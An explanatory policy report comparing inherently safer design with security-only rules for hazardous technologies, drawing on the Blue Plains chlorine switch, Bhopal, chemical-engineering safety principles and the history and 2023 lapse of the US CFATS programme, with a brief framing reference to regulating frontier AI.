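# Requiring Inherently Safer Design or Only Security Measures: How to Regulate Hazardous Technologies, from Chemical Plants to Frontier AI

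## Two ways to regulate a dangerous technology

A water-treatment plant that disinfects with chlorine gas stores tonnes of poison on site. The operator can guard the gas better, with fences, cameras and background checks on staff, or switch to a disinfectant that would do little harm if it escaped. Regulators can require only that operators guard a hazard well, or they can require operators to reduce the hazard itself, where practicable, by changing the process or product. Engineers call this inherently safer design; American statutes and debates often call it inherently safer technology.

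Since the attacks of 11 September 2001, American legislators, chemical companies, unions and environmental groups have argued, mostly about chemical plants, over whether the law should require inherently safer design or only security measures. The same choice now arises for artificial intelligence. If a model can help someone carry out a cyberattack, a law can require its developer to reduce that ability, or only to restrict who uses the model and for what.

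### Chlorine at Blue Plains

Managers at the Blue Plains wastewater plant in Washington tried both approaches in the autumn of 2001. On the morning of September 11, six 90-ton railcars of chlorine and sulphur dioxide stood at the plant, four miles from the Capitol. George Hawkins, head of the utility that runs the plant, told a House subcommittee in 2011 that a catastrophic leak could have killed and injured many people within ten miles (*Preventing Chemical Terrorism*). Managers first doubled security and called for Coast Guard patrols on the river beside the plant (Ridgley 2004, *Water Woes in a Post 9/11 World*). The deputy manager then decided that the plant had to get rid of its chlorine.

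Within 60 days of the attacks, engineers had a temporary system running on sodium hypochlorite, a stronger form of household bleach, and the railcars were gone. The permanent system followed by October 2003. The change was quick partly because staff worried about accidental leaks had already put a replacement project into the plant's ten-year capital plan, and the threat of terrorism made it the top priority.

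The conversion cost $16.4 million, including the temporary equipment. The yearly bill for chemicals rose from about $800,000 to more than $2 million, an increase of roughly 60 cents for each of the utility's two million customers. GAO, the auditing agency of Congress, found lower actual and projected capital costs, between about $650,000 and just over $13 million, at the large wastewater plants it examined. Blue Plains would be expected to cost more because it is, by Hawkins's account, the largest plant of its type in the world.

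Hawkins told the subcommittee that the switch had removed the threat of harmful exposure for 1.7 million people living nearby. It also cut accidents and the amount of training staff needed. He went too far in claiming that no risk to the public remained. Manufacturers use chlorine to make bleach, and Chemical Processing's *Washington targets plant security* (2006) pointed out that more demand for bleach means more chlorine in transport and in bleach factories, which moves some of the danger elsewhere. How much moves depends on the supplier. A factory can make bleach from salt, water and electricity without bringing in chlorine by rail, but Scientific American's *Debate Rises on Whether to Ban Chlorine* puts the cost of such a factory at about $30 million, compared with $2 million or less for one that uses delivered gas.

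Hawkins was proud of the conversion but opposed a federal law requiring others to do the same. He cited an informal 2009 survey by the National Association of Clean Water Agencies, in which 66% of the utilities that answered had already stopped using chlorine gas, and concluded that local decisions were working. The survey can also support the other side, since only a fifth of the utilities still using the gas planned to switch within one or two years.

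### Hazard, risk, accident and attack

In this report, a hazard is a property or quantity of something that can cause harm, whether or not anyone guards it. The risk lexicon that the US Department of Homeland Security issued for its own staff defines the term a little more loosely, as a "natural or man-made source or cause of harm or difficulty" (DHS 2010). Risk combines how likely harm is with how large it would be. A fence around ninety tons of chlorine can therefore lower the risk, but the hazard stays the same.

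Hazardous technologies can cause harm through accidents, including those caused by negligence or error, or through deliberate attacks. In January 2005, a freight train carrying tankers of chlorine hit a parked train in rural Graniteville, South Carolina, killing nine people and injuring at least 529. Background checks and cameras would have done little to prevent this accident. Much of the case for changing the process is that a plant that no longer receives chlorine avoids releases from derailments and corroded valves as well as from bombs, while most security spending is aimed at attacks.

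### The security formula

Analysts of terrorism usually break risk into three factors:

**Risk = threat × vulnerability × consequence**

Threat is the likelihood that someone attempts an attack, which depends on both intent and capability. Vulnerability is the likelihood that an attempted attack succeeds. Consequence is the harm a successful attack does. Guards and locks reduce vulnerability and can also reduce threat by deterring attackers. A safer process mainly reduces consequence.

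An example in the DHS lexicon shows the arithmetic for the first two factors. The chance of an attempted attack is 5%, the guards fail to stop an attempt 10% of the time, and the security equipment fails 30% of the time, independently of the guards. An attempt therefore succeeds with probability 0.1 × 0.3, or 3%, and the overall chance of a successful attack is 0.05 × 0.03, or 0.15%. If a successful attack would kill 2,000 people, a figure invented here, the expected loss is 0.0015 × 2,000, or three deaths. Better equipment that fails only 10% of the time would reduce this to one death. With the original guards and equipment, a substitute chemical that could kill at most 20 people would reduce it to 0.03.

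Those numbers favor substitution because they assume a nearly harmless substitute exists. If an operator could cut its stock of chlorine, and with it the possible deaths, by only a tenth, the expected loss would fall to 2.7, and the better equipment would help far more. Much of the dispute over chemical plants is about which of these two situations is typical.

Multiplying threat, vulnerability and consequence is also flawed because it treats them as independent, even though attackers choose their targets. The National Research Council's *Review of the Department of Homeland Security's Approach to Risk Analysis* (2010) explains that an intelligent adversary looks for places where vulnerability and consequence are both high, so the threat to one site changes whenever a defender hardens it or a neighbouring site. The review accepts that risk is some function of the three factors and judges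 the framework generally appropriate for organising information, but it rejects the simple product when the factors depend on one another.

This dependence can make a security measure look better or worse than it is. If barriers go up around one of several government buildings, attackers may pick an unprotected one instead. Analysts will overstate what the barriers achieved if they ignore this switch, and understate it if they ignore deterrence, since some attackers give up, or lose time and run a greater risk of being caught. DHS calls a change of target or method "threat shifting" and notes that it can raise total risk if attackers move to something deadlier.

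Reducing a hazard can also reduce the threat of attack, because a site where attackers can do less harm attracts less interest. Supporters of safer-design laws counted on this effect. But safer design, like a fence, can divert attackers to other sites. An attacker who finds only bleach at Blue Plains can look for a plant that still keeps chlorine. The country then gains less than Washington does, at least until the other plants convert or protect themselves.

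### Bhopal

The accident that shaped modern thinking about hazardous stocks happened on the night of 2 December 1984, at a pesticide plant in Bhopal, India, run by a subsidiary of the American company Union Carbide. Water got into a tank of methyl isocyanate and reacted with it, and heat and pressure built up until a safety valve opened. More than 40 tons escaped into the surrounding city. Methyl isocyanate was an intermediate, which the plant made and then used to produce pesticides, but the plant was not making it at the time, according to the National Research Council's *The Use and Storage of Methyl Isocyanate (MIC) at Bayer CropScience* (2012).

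Most of the safeguards that should have protected the city from a leak at the tank were out of service (Broughton 2005, *The Bhopal disaster and its aftermath*). Staff had drained the coolant from the tank's refrigeration unit for use elsewhere in the plant. The scrubber, which should have neutralised escaping gas, had been off for three weeks, and the flare that should have burned it had been out of action for three months. An emergency water curtain remained, but it was not designed for a release of that size. About 3,800 people died almost immediately. Estimates for the first few days run as high as 10,000 deaths, and a reported 15,000 to 20,000 people died prematurely over the next two decades.

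The deaths depended on both poor upkeep and a much earlier decision to store tens of tons of the intermediate, methyl isocyanate, in bulk. The plant was losing money, and managers had cut staff and neglected maintenance. The National Research Council treats serious flaws in management as a root cause. Working refrigeration would have slowed the reaction, and a working scrubber and flare would have destroyed at least some of the gas. But a plant with a small stock could have killed far fewer people, even if its scrubber had been just as badly neglected. Large German and Japanese chemical firms would not store methyl isocyanate in large tanks, as *The export of hazardous industries in 2015* records.

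Union Carbide blamed sabotage, though Broughton reports that numerous independent sources disputed this. The cause would have mattered little to the people living near the plant, because water entering the tank would have produced the same cloud whether someone let it in deliberately or by accident.

### American law since 1990

Bhopal pushed American regulators towards managing hazards better. In the Clean Air Act Amendments of 1990, Congress called for workplace rules on process safety, which the Occupational Safety and Health Administration issued in 1992, and for the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) regulations on its Risk Management Program, known as the RMP rule. Both sets of rules generally accept the hazard and require the operator to control it. After September 2001 the debate turned to terrorism, and Congress considered chemical security bills in every session from 2002. In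 November 2005 New Jersey ordered security standards for 140 plants and told 43 of them to study whether they could use smaller stocks or less dangerous materials. A House committee approved a similar duty in 2006 for the highest-risk sites nationwide, but Congress instead authorised a programme covering only security, the Chemical Facility Anti-Terrorism Standards (CFATS), and exempted the water sector, including Blue Plains. A 2009 House bill to add a design mandate never became law, and Congress kept the programme going through short extensions. In *Overcoming a stalemate*, Johnson found both sides entrenched during one of these extensions. A steelworkers' union official complained that the programme let companies settle for fences and cameras when substitution "gets rid of the target", while an industry lobbyist said a design mandate would hurt consumers and the economy. CFATS lapsed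 in July 2023 without Congress having settled whether to require safer design.

The accident rules have meanwhile gone back and forth with each change of president, as the law firm Beveridge & Diamond's *RMP Rulemaking Redux* describes. In 2017 the Obama administration's EPA required chemical, petroleum and paper manufacturers to analyse safer technology. The first Trump administration withdrew that requirement in 2019, before anyone had to comply. In 2024 the Biden administration again required analysis and also required a subset of refineries and chemical plants to act on the results, with compliance due in May 2027. EPA's *Accidental Release Prevention Requirements* (2026), a proposal published that February, would drop both requirements for existing processes and require analysis only for newly designed and built ones. As of August 2026, the final rule was expected before the end of the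 year, according to Spencer Fane's *EPA Proposes Significant Revisions to Risk Management Program Regulations* (2026). If it follows the proposal, existing plants will not have had to comply with either the 2017 or the 2024 requirement to analyse safer technology.

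## What makes a design inherently safer

Trevor Kletz, a senior safety adviser at the British company Imperial Chemical Industries, first set out the idea of inherently safer design in full in a 1977 lecture called "What you don't have, can't leak". Three years earlier, an explosion at a chemical plant in Flixborough, England, had killed 28 people. Kletz asked why plants kept such large quantities of flammable or toxic material, and why their processes had to run at such high temperatures and pressures. He argued that engineers should remove hazards where they can and rely on safety equipment and procedures only for those that remain. According to the National Research Council, he first used the term "intrinsically safer" but later changed it because it already had a meaning for electrical equipment.

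### Four principles

Engineers now usually sort Kletz's advice under four verbs: minimise, substitute, moderate and simplify. A manufacturer minimises by holding less of the dangerous material, for example by making TNT in a continuous reactor of a few gallons instead of a batch reactor of thousands. Blue Plains substituted when it switched from chlorine gas to bleach. An operator moderates by keeping a material in a milder form or under milder conditions, for example by storing ammonia dissolved in water instead of as a pure liquid. Simplifying means removing steps and equipment that give people chances to make mistakes. *Achieving Inherently Safer Designs* describes how developers cut a DNA synthesis process from four steps to two and used fewer solvents and reagents.

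The principles can conflict. Heikkilä (1999) points out in *Inherent safety in process plant design* that milder conditions may slow a reaction, so that material stays in the reactor longer and more of it is there at any moment. Lists of the principles also differ. According to Heikkilä, Kletz's list has twelve entries and ends with training and procedures, which most engineers would not call inherent.

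Some hazards can't be removed by any of the four strategies. Petrol is dangerous because it burns, which is also why people buy it. Hendershot and Berger (2006), in *Inherently Safer Design and Chemical Plant Security and Safety*, a statement for a Senate committee, used this example to argue that as long as vehicles run on petrol, someone has to store large amounts of it somewhere.

### The order of controls

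Engineers rank safety measures in four levels: inherent, passive, active and procedural. In a plant that uses a flammable solvent, replacing the solvent with water is an inherent measure because it removes the fire hazard. A dike around the solvent tank is passive because it holds a spill by its shape alone. A sprinkler and a control system that stops the reactor from overflowing are both active because they have to detect a problem and respond. A procedural measure depends on people, such as an operator trained to watch the solvent level and shut off the feed.

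Active and procedural measures have to work at the moment of danger, and people can switch them off, neglect them or forget them beforehand. At Bhopal, the refrigeration, scrubber and flare were all out of service while the methyl isocyanate stayed in its tank. Poor maintenance caused those failures, but an attacker can cause similar ones deliberately by cutting a cable or disabling a sensor. Hendershot and Berger explain that nobody can defeat inherent features, however, "without changing the process". At the plant that switched to water, for example, an intruder who got past every lock would have no solvent to ignite.

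Managers can change the process back, but that usually means new equipment and new supplies, which take time and are hard to hide. Some measures that engineers class as inherent are much easier to undo. For example, the design checklist from the American Institute of Chemical Engineers (AIChE, 2019) lists just-in-time deliveries under "minimise". A small tank physically limits how much a plant can store, but just-in-time deliveries keep the stock small only while the purchasing department keeps ordering small amounts, so they depend on people following a procedure.

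An inherent measure also limits the worst case. Even if the whole stock escapes in the worst possible weather, the release cannot exceed a known size, and the National Research Council treats this upper bound as a distinctive advantage. Adding safeguards makes the worst case less likely, though often by less than calculated. If three safeguards each fail one time in ten, independently of one another, all three fail together one time in a thousand. If there is also a 1% chance that a single event, such as an earthquake or a cut in the maintenance budget, disables all three, the chance of total failure rises to 0.01 + 0.99 × 0.001, or about 1.1%, eleven times as high.

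Those figures are invented, but the Council found that analysts often leave out shared causes and human error, and so underestimate how often guarded plants fail. This error roughly cancels out when they compare two similar plants, but when they compare a heavily guarded process with an inherently safer one, it makes the safer design look less worthwhile than it is. Judging from accident investigations, the Council thinks companies may be choosing guards where a safer design would protect people much better at reasonable cost.

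Operators still need the lower levels, because almost every process has several hazards and probably no plant can eliminate all of them through design.

### The definition of 2010

While Congress was debating whether to require safer design, the Department of Homeland Security asked engineers to define the term. The Center for Chemical Process Safety responded with *Definition for Inherently Safer Technology in Production, Transportation, Storage, and Use* (2010). The Center is part of the American Institute of Chemical Engineers, which founded it after Bhopal, and Hendershot and Berger both worked there. The Center held three workshops in February and March 2010 and received more than 150 written comments at the second.

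Under the definition, inherently safer technology "permanently eliminates or reduces hazards to avoid or reduce the consequences of incidents". Options include removing or reducing a hazard, substituting a less hazardous material and using less hazardous conditions. Engineers can also design a process so that human error, equipment failure or deliberate harm is less likely or does less damage.

The Center for Chemical Process Safety distinguishes removing a hazard from reducing it. A first-order change removes one particular hazard completely, as when a decorator uses water-based paint to avoid a flammable solvent. A second-order change leaves some of the hazard in place. The small TNT reactor is second-order because a few gallons of TNT can still explode.

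The Center also counts some changes that only make an accident less likely, if they come from the design of the equipment and not from an added safety device. In its example, too much raw material in a vessel can set off a runaway reaction. If the feed tank holds exactly enough for one batch, an operator can hardly add too much by mistake. In workshop slides on a similar tank, the consultancy Chilworth Technology notes that adding too much would be just as bad as before, but someone would have to fill and empty the tank many times to do it. The design therefore works well against carelessness but less well against a saboteur with enough time. Because the hazard itself is unchanged, a law that told operators to reduce hazards would not cover this design unless legislators adopted the Center's wider definition.

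"Inherently safer" is a comparison, so the Center insists that anyone who applies the term to a technology must name the alternative, the hazard, the place and the people exposed. For example, companies introduced chlorofluorocarbons as refrigerants because they did not burn and were not very poisonous, which made them inherently safer in both respects than the refrigerants of the time. Scientists later found that they did long-term damage to the environment. Many of the replacements are better for the environment but more flammable or more toxic.

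An engineer's options also depend on how far the project has progressed. A research chemist can look for a reaction that never produces the dangerous intermediate. A plant's designer can still choose the site and the size of the vessels. Once the plant is running, the cheap changes are mostly shorter pipes, smaller stocks and better procedures. In a case Hendershot has described, engineers replaced a large batch reactor with a much smaller continuous one. The research took a team several years, and building the new plant and getting it to run reliably took another year and millions of dollars. He also co-wrote a paper showing that the small reactor could be less safe than the large one during sudden disturbances, such as a feed pump losing power.

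Choosing early also has a drawback, because engineers have the most options when they know little about the plant. Heikkilä notes that in preliminary design they know the raw materials, the products and a rough range of temperatures and pressures, but not the layout or the details of the equipment.

The Department had wanted a definition that would let people quantify the safety of different processes and select the safest, but the Center did not supply one. It found no consensus on how to measure inherent safety and no clear boundary between inherently safer technology and other ways of controlling risk. To produce a single score, someone would have to decide how much weight to give fire, explosion, immediate poisoning, chronic poisoning and environmental damage. The Center suggested ranking the options separately for each hazard and then using formal decision analysis for the particular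 site. A company can do this, but it would be much harder for an inspector checking compliance at hundreds of plants.

Many workshop participants worked for chemical and oil companies, and their industry was lobbying against a design mandate, so they had some reason to stress the difficulties. Kletz, who had commented on an earlier draft, endorsed the final one and hoped it would help the senators pressing for compulsory adoption better understand the technique's "strengths and limitations". Academic researchers who wanted a measure and spent years trying to build one ran into the same weighting problem.

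### An index and its weights

One of the earliest attempts to measure inherent safety was the Prototype Index of Inherent Safety, which Edwards and Lawrence published in 1993 for comparing different chemical routes to the same product. As Heikkilä describes it, the index scores each route on seven properties. Inventory, flammability, explosiveness and toxicity make up a chemical score, and temperature, pressure and yield make up a process score. Yield matters because a low-yield reaction needs more recycling and a larger reactor. The index divides the possible values of each property into bands, gives each band a number of points, and adds up the points for each route. The route with the lowest total is the safest by this measure.

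The index suits early design because it needs little information, but Heikkilä objects that it concentrates on the reaction and neglects the rest of the plant, which usually contains most of the equipment. It has no term for the heat a reaction gives off, for corrosion, or for chemicals that react dangerously if they mix by accident. Heikkilä's own index adds these, along with scores for the type of equipment and how the units connect. The original index's seven properties also do not cover where the plant is or how its materials arrive, so a plant in a desert and one beside a school can get the same score.

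Adding points together also hides a judgement about which dangers matter most. Suppose one route scores 6 for toxicity and 2 for flammability, another scores 2 and 5, and they are equal on everything else. The totals are 8 and 7, so the second route looks safer. If flammability counts double, the totals become 10 and 12, and the first route looks safer even though the chemistry is the same.

Heikkilä accepts this criticism but replies that any total needs weights, and that users can't compare results if they each pick different ones. That reply has some force for a regulator, who could fix the weights for everyone but would then have to defend them against companies whose processes scored badly. In practice the question has hardly come up. The National Research Council listed more than thirty publications on assessment methods from 2002 to 2010 but found that industry had barely used such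 tools, partly because they were complex and required subjective judgement.

### Three hard cases

A smaller tank minimises the amount of a hazardous chemical on site, but it needs refilling more often. In *The Chemical Facility Antiterrorism Act of 2009*, testimony to a House committee for the American Chemical Society, Langerman (2009) described a plant that replaced a 19,000-pound bromine tank with two 3,100-pound cylinders, cutting the stock on site by 67%. A tanker had been delivering 15,000 pounds every couple of months, and under the new plan a truck would bring one cylinder about once a month. The design team's analyses of the consequences of a release and of the overall risk both favoured the cylinders.

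At other plants, a smaller tank may mean replacing rail cars with many more trucks, which moves danger onto the roads. Two groups can also disagree about whether a change is safer and both be right, because they face different hazards. The Center compares ten one-ton cylinders of toxic gas with a single ten-ton truckload. Residents a few miles away are safer with the cylinders because the largest possible release is smaller, but operators are safer with the truck because they have to connect and disconnect one container instead of ten. Theft is another hazard. Langerman's bromine cylinders were the size of those that shops use to fill balloons, and a thief could remove one far more easily than a fixed tank.

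Switching to a diluted form of a chemical also does not guarantee a smaller hazard, because the quantity may change. Langerman's other example was a boiler that needed ammonia to clean its exhaust. The first design carried liquid ammonia through some 600 feet of pipe. This worried the engineers, so they proposed a solution of ammonia in water, which is less hazardous to handle. A formal review then found that the system using the solution could release 7,900 pounds of ammonia, compared with 530 pounds for the system using liquid ammonia, and the team went back to liquid ammonia. Pounds released are only one measure of hazard, and Langerman lists others, such as the area a release would affect and how often releases would happen.

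Langerman argued for incentives instead of new regulation, and used his ammonia example to show how easily a simple rule could go wrong. But in both of his cases, an ordinary safety review compared the options and reached a clear answer.

The third case is a reactor with walls thick enough to contain a runaway reaction. The National Research Council reports that engineers disagree about how to classify it. Some call it inherently safer because the strength is part of the vessel and no one can switch it off. Others call it passive because the reaction can still run away and produce the same high pressure. The second view fits the idea of a hazard better, since the vessel contains the danger without removing it. Corrosion can also weaken the walls over time, so someone has to keep inspecting them. Heikkilä adds that building for the highest possible pressure is often impractical, and that plants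 then nearly always also need a relief system with a flare or scrubber, the kind of equipment that was out of service at Bhopal.

If a law requiring inherently safer design counts a thick wall as such a design, a company can comply without reducing any hazard. Excluding the wall, however, would deny the company credit for a measure that may be nearly as dependable as removing the hazard.

### The same order in machinery

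Machinery designers, like chemical engineers, are expected to put design before guards. *Assurance Cases as Foundation Stone for Auditing AI-enabled and Autonomous Systems* (Adler and Klaes, 2022) explains the three steps in ISO 12100, the international machinery standard. The designer first looks for an inherently safe design, for example by avoiding sharp edges or fitting a weaker motor so that a moving part cannot hit anyone hard. If a hazard cannot be designed out, the designer adds technical protection, such as a light barrier that stops the machine when someone reaches in. Warning signs and instructions come last, for the risk that remains. European machinery law gives this order legal force.

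The standard uses the term "inherently safe" design, while chemical engineers prefer "safer" because no process is free of danger. In both fields the ranking has a drawback. Adler and Klaes give the example of a robot that works alongside people. Limiting the speed and force of its gripper reduces the risk at all times, but also makes the robot slower when nobody is near. A sensor that slows the gripper only when a person approaches would keep the robot more useful, but safety would then depend on the sensor detecting the person every time.

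## What a security performance standard requires

The CFATS programme, which Congress created in 2006, required operators of high-risk sites to protect their chemicals to a set standard but let them choose the measures. Unlike European machinery law, it did not give design priority over protective measures.

### Means, results and plans

A regulator who wants a chlorine tank protected can write a prescriptive rule or a performance rule. A prescriptive rule specifies the means, such as an eight-foot fence with cameras. An inspector can check compliance in an afternoon, but the fence may do little at a site that attackers can reach by river, and the operator has no reason to look for anything better. A performance rule specifies the result, for example that police must be able to arrive before an intruder reaches the tank. The operator can choose the cheapest way to achieve this, but the inspector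 needs some way to tell whether it would work.

A planning rule requires the operator to study the site's weaknesses, write a plan to deal with them and follow it, without specifying the measures or the result. This suits dangers that differ from site to site and that operators understand better than officials do, although a company can write a thorough plan and still choose weak measures.

A U.S. Senate committee made the usual argument for performance rules in its report on a separate chemical security bill in the same Congress, saying that each site can choose "the most economical and effective means" of protection. The committee also wanted the measures to be proportional to each site's risk.

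CFATS combined all three types. Every high-risk site had to go through a planning process, and the resulting plan had to meet a list of performance standards. In 2014 Congress added a prescriptive option by allowing DHS to publish model plans with specific measures, which lower-risk sites could adopt instead of writing their own plans.

### From the chemical list to the inspection

DHS set out the process in *Chemical Facility Anti-Terrorism Standards* (2007), a regulation that starts from a list of dangerous chemicals. The list had 322 entries, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Chemical Facility Security* (2014). DHS sorted the chemicals by whether an attacker might release them on site, steal them, or sabotage or contaminate them.

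Each entry had a threshold quantity, with detailed rules for counting. An operator had to count a toxic chemical in a mixture if it made up at least 1% of the weight, but could ignore propane in tanks of 10,000 pounds or less. The threshold for certain chemical weapons was 100 grams for all of them combined.

An operator holding a threshold quantity had 60 days to complete an online questionnaire called the Top-Screen. DHS used the answers to decide whether the site was high-risk, so crossing the threshold did not by itself bring a site into the programme. By late 2014, operators had completed the questionnaire for more than 36,000 sites. DHS had requested a fuller assessment for over 7,800 of these sites and classed about 3,700 as high-risk.

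This screening relied on companies to report themselves. The West Fertilizer Company in Texas had not, although it appears to have held more than the threshold quantities, and DHS did not find out before the company's site exploded in April 2013.

DHS placed the high-risk sites in four tiers. In April 2014, Tier 1, the most dangerous, had 121 sites, and Tier 4 had 2,542. All four tiers faced the same standards, but sites in more dangerous tiers needed stronger measures to meet them.

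The operator then had 90 days to write a security vulnerability assessment. This covered potential targets, possible threats from outsiders and insiders, weaknesses in existing protection, the harm an attack could do and feasible countermeasures. A site security plan followed within 120 days, in which the operator had to match security measures to each weakness and explain how those measures would deal with particular kinds of attack, such as a vehicle bomb or an armed assault.

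The plan had to satisfy 18 performance standards. Many were about keeping people away from the chemicals by securing the perimeter, controlling access and checking staff backgrounds. Others covered theft, sabotage by insiders and cyberattacks. The rest were mostly about management, including training, emergency plans, incident reports and records.

The standard on deterring, detecting and delaying attacks comes closest to naming a measurable result. The operator must detect an attack early enough, and delay it long enough, for someone to respond before it succeeds. If an intruder detected at the fence needs six minutes to reach the chlorine and the police need ten minutes to arrive, the plan falls four minutes short. The operator could meet the standard by adding barriers, moving the sensors further out or stationing armed guards on site.

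DHS staff reviewed each plan on paper, visited the site and then issued a letter of approval. They normally gave 24 hours' notice of an inspection. If an operator failed to comply, DHS first ordered it to fix the violation, and could fine it (originally up to $25,000 a day) or close the site only if it ignored the order.

DHS had no chemical security office or inspectors when Congress gave it this job. By December 2014, more than seven years after the regulation took effect, DHS had approved plans for only 900 sites. A report commissioned by Senator Tom Coburn that year called CFATS "a broken program that is not making us measurably safer" (Insurance Journal, 2014). The law passed that December let operators in Tiers 3 and 4 certify their own plans under penalty of perjury, with DHS checking afterwards.

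### The clause that ruled out a design mandate

The 2006 law barred DHS from rejecting a plan "based on the presence or absence of a particular security measure", but allowed it to reject a plan that failed the performance standards, according to *Authorizing Statute for the Chemical Facility Anti-terrorism Standards Regulations*. Congress repeated the bar word for word in 2014, as the U.S. Code's *Chemical Facility Anti-Terrorism Standards Program* (2021) shows. It changed only the other half of the clause, to require DHS to reject a plan that failed the standards.

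Officials can enforce a design mandate only if they can reject a plan that lacks a safer design, at least when one is practicable, and this clause barred them from doing so. If a plant's guards, fences and alarms met the standards, DHS had to approve its plan even if an inspector found that the plant could cheaply replace its chlorine. The clause also protected operators from demands for particular fences or cameras.

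Unions, academics, state agencies and others had asked the Department of Homeland Security (DHS) to include safer technology in the regulation. In the notes published with it, DHS (2007) replied that the ban on judging plans by particular measures applied to inherently safer technologies. It added that companies were free to adopt these technologies and might reduce both their risk and their regulatory burden by doing so.

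That reply applies more to a duty to adopt a safer design than to a duty to study one. A study is not a security measure, and operators already had to analyse countermeasures in their vulnerability assessments. DHS could arguably have asked them to consider holding smaller stocks as part of those assessments, as long as it did not reject a plan because the operator decided against the change.

DHS might also have tried to avoid the clause by setting a very strict performance standard. If the standard had required that the worst possible release harm no more than ten people, for example, many plants could have complied only by reducing their stocks. Officials could then have rejected plans for failing the standard, as the law allowed. But the 2006 law also gave operators the right to choose a combination of security measures, and a standard that only one measure could meet would have left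 them no choice. The regulation came closest to requiring smaller stocks when it listed "reduced value targets" among the ways to deter an attack. Operators could count a smaller stock as one of these targets, but they did not have to reduce their stocks.

The restriction came out of a political bargain in 2006. The chemical industry had feared that a federal agency would dictate manufacturing processes and second-guess plant engineers, and the deal moved away from requiring safer technology, according to the law firm Smith, Gambrell & Russell's *The Broad Reach of Chemical Security Regulations*. But the restriction applied only to DHS. In a 2007 amendment, Congress confirmed that states could set stricter chemical security rules unless those rules actually conflicted with the federal law.

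### The reward for holding less

DHS could not require operators to keep smaller stocks of dangerous chemicals, but it could give them a reason to. Officials decided which sites were high-risk based mainly on the quantities and concentrations of dangerous chemicals there, according to GAO's *Chemical Security*, published in September 2026. An operator that held less could move to a lower tier, where weaker measures were enough, or leave the programme. Companies had asked for a way to leave while DHS was drafting the regulation, and DHS let them seek a new decision as soon as they changed their operations, without waiting for the next scheduled review.

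The incentive was strongest for sites close to a threshold. With a hypothetical threshold of 10,000 pounds, a company holding 11,000 pounds of a chemical could drop below it with a small change. A company holding 200,000 pounds would remove far more of the chemical by halving its stock, but it would still be well over the threshold and might stay in the same tier. Some operators could also get below a threshold just by taking smaller deliveries more often.

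DHS counted 4,133 sites in the programme in April 2014, including 841 still awaiting a final decision on their tier, and about 3,200 in 2023. The net fall of more than 900 does not show how many sites reduced their stocks, because some sites may have closed, new ones may have joined, and DHS may have judged others differently on the same facts.

DHS had already reclassified sites in that way once, without requiring any of them to remove chemicals. In 2010 its staff found an error in one of the tools for estimating risk and thought they had fixed it. A new acting director came across the problem again in 2011, and DHS reviewed about 500 sites. The number in Tier 1 fell from 219 to 102, and some sites left the programme, according to the Congressional Research Service.

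Even a count limited to sites that had cut their stocks would not show that CFATS caused the cuts. Companies also change processes because prices rise, products change or managers worry about accidents. Blue Plains, for example, stopped using chlorine years before CFATS existed. To estimate the programme's effect, researchers would need to compare changes at regulated sites with changes at similar unregulated ones over the same period.

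### Measuring performance when attacks are rare

Under many performance rules, inspectors can measure the result directly, for example by testing whether the smoke from a chimney is within a legal limit. Chemical security measures are meant to prevent or defeat attacks, but terrorists attack chemical plants too rarely for anyone to measure whether the measures work.

A long period without a successful attack is weak evidence that a security programme works. Suppose attackers would succeed at one American chemical site every ten years on average, and a programme halves that rate. If attacks occur independently, the chance of sixteen years without a successful one is about 20% without the programme and 45% with it. A clean record would be only about twice as likely if the programme worked, and the record of a single plant would provide almost no evidence.

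DHS therefore had to judge the parts of a security system instead of its final result. An inspector can test some parts by setting off an alarm, timing a guard's response or checking whether a former employee's badge still opens the gate. The regulation required operators to test their security equipment regularly, record any faults and run drills. Deterrence is much harder to test, because inspectors can rarely find out why an attacker stayed away.

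The standards also left a lot to judgement. An operator had to "deter insider sabotage", for instance, but the regulation did not specify how much deterrence was enough. *Risk-Based Performance Standards Guidance* (2009) explained how officials interpreted the standards and evaluated compliance. Guidance like this helps companies, but it can turn a performance rule into something closer to a prescriptive one, since copying the regulator's examples is safer than defending a new idea. In 2014, Congress went further by requiring operators who certified their own plans to explain any important departure from new guidance that listed specific measures.

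The name "performance standard" is fair if performance means how well the alarms, barriers and guards work, but misleading if it suggests that DHS knew how much the standards reduced the chance or the harm of an attack. In *Critical Infrastructure Protection* (2018), GAO found that DHS had become better at identifying high-risk sites but urged it to measure how much the programme had reduced their vulnerability. According to the compliance company 3E, a later DHS study credited CFATS with a 60% increase in security at chemical facilities. That figure must come from scoring the protection at each site, so it does not mean that the risk of a successful attack fell by 60%.

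People living near the plants had even less information. The law restricted access to vulnerability assessments, security plans and inspection documents because an attacker could use them. In 2007, someone suggested that DHS publish its approval letters with the sensitive details removed, but officials declined to set up any system for informing the public at that stage. Private citizens also could not sue a company to enforce the law.

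### The lapse of 2023

Congress had always given CFATS an expiry date and extended the programme four times, most recently in July 2020, according to Bulk Transporter's *Congress allows Chemical Facility Anti-Terrorism Standards to expire*. In July 2023 the House voted to renew it again. Senator Rand Paul blocked a fast vote in the Senate, and Congress left for its summer recess without a deal, as Bloomberg Government's *Chemical Industry Warns of Risks as Congress Lets Rule Lapse* reported. The programme's legal authority ended that month.

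The regulation still appeared in the eCFR, the government's online code, in August 2026, but the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), the DHS agency that ran the programme, could no longer enforce it. CISA had lost its power to make companies report their chemicals, assess their weaknesses or admit inspectors. Operators now decide for themselves how much security they need, and CFATS no longer gives them a reason to keep their stocks small.

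CISA officials told GAO that past inspections had found problems such as missing background checks and incomplete alarm systems that could have let trespassers in undetected. But when GAO asked in June 2026, nearly three years after the programme lapsed, CISA had not assessed how much the lapse had affected security.

Officials and companies agreed that the worst loss when CFATS ended was the vetting of staff for links to terrorism. Companies can check criminal records, but only the government can check names against its terrorist watchlist. By then, CISA was continuously vetting about 500,000 people who had or wanted access to sensitive parts of chemical sites. It had found 13 people on the watchlist, or about one in 38,000. CISA spent around $500,000 a year on the vetting for about eight years, or roughly $300,000 for each match, not counting companies' spending.

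A match means the government had recorded some link to terrorism, which does not prove that the person planned to attack a plant. Still, one insider can get past most of the fences and cameras that the other standards required. Four months after the lapse, CISA estimated that companies had made access decisions about some 36,000 people without these checks, and that the checks would probably have found one more person with known or suspected terrorist ties, according to Chemistry World.

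GAO recommended that CISA find a way for companies to have staff vetted voluntarily. DHS rejected this in August 2026, citing legal, privacy and resource problems, and argued that its existing advice and training were enough. GAO stood by the recommendation because advice cannot give a company access to the watchlist.

CISA also has far fewer people to give advice. Its two main divisions for this work had 214 active staff dedicated to the chemical sector in September 2024 and 52 a year later. The agency stopped most of its site assessments and no longer sends inspectors to support individual plants. Representatives of six chemical companies and three trade associations told GAO that operators no longer knew whom to call with security questions. GAO cautions that a group this small can't represent the whole industry.

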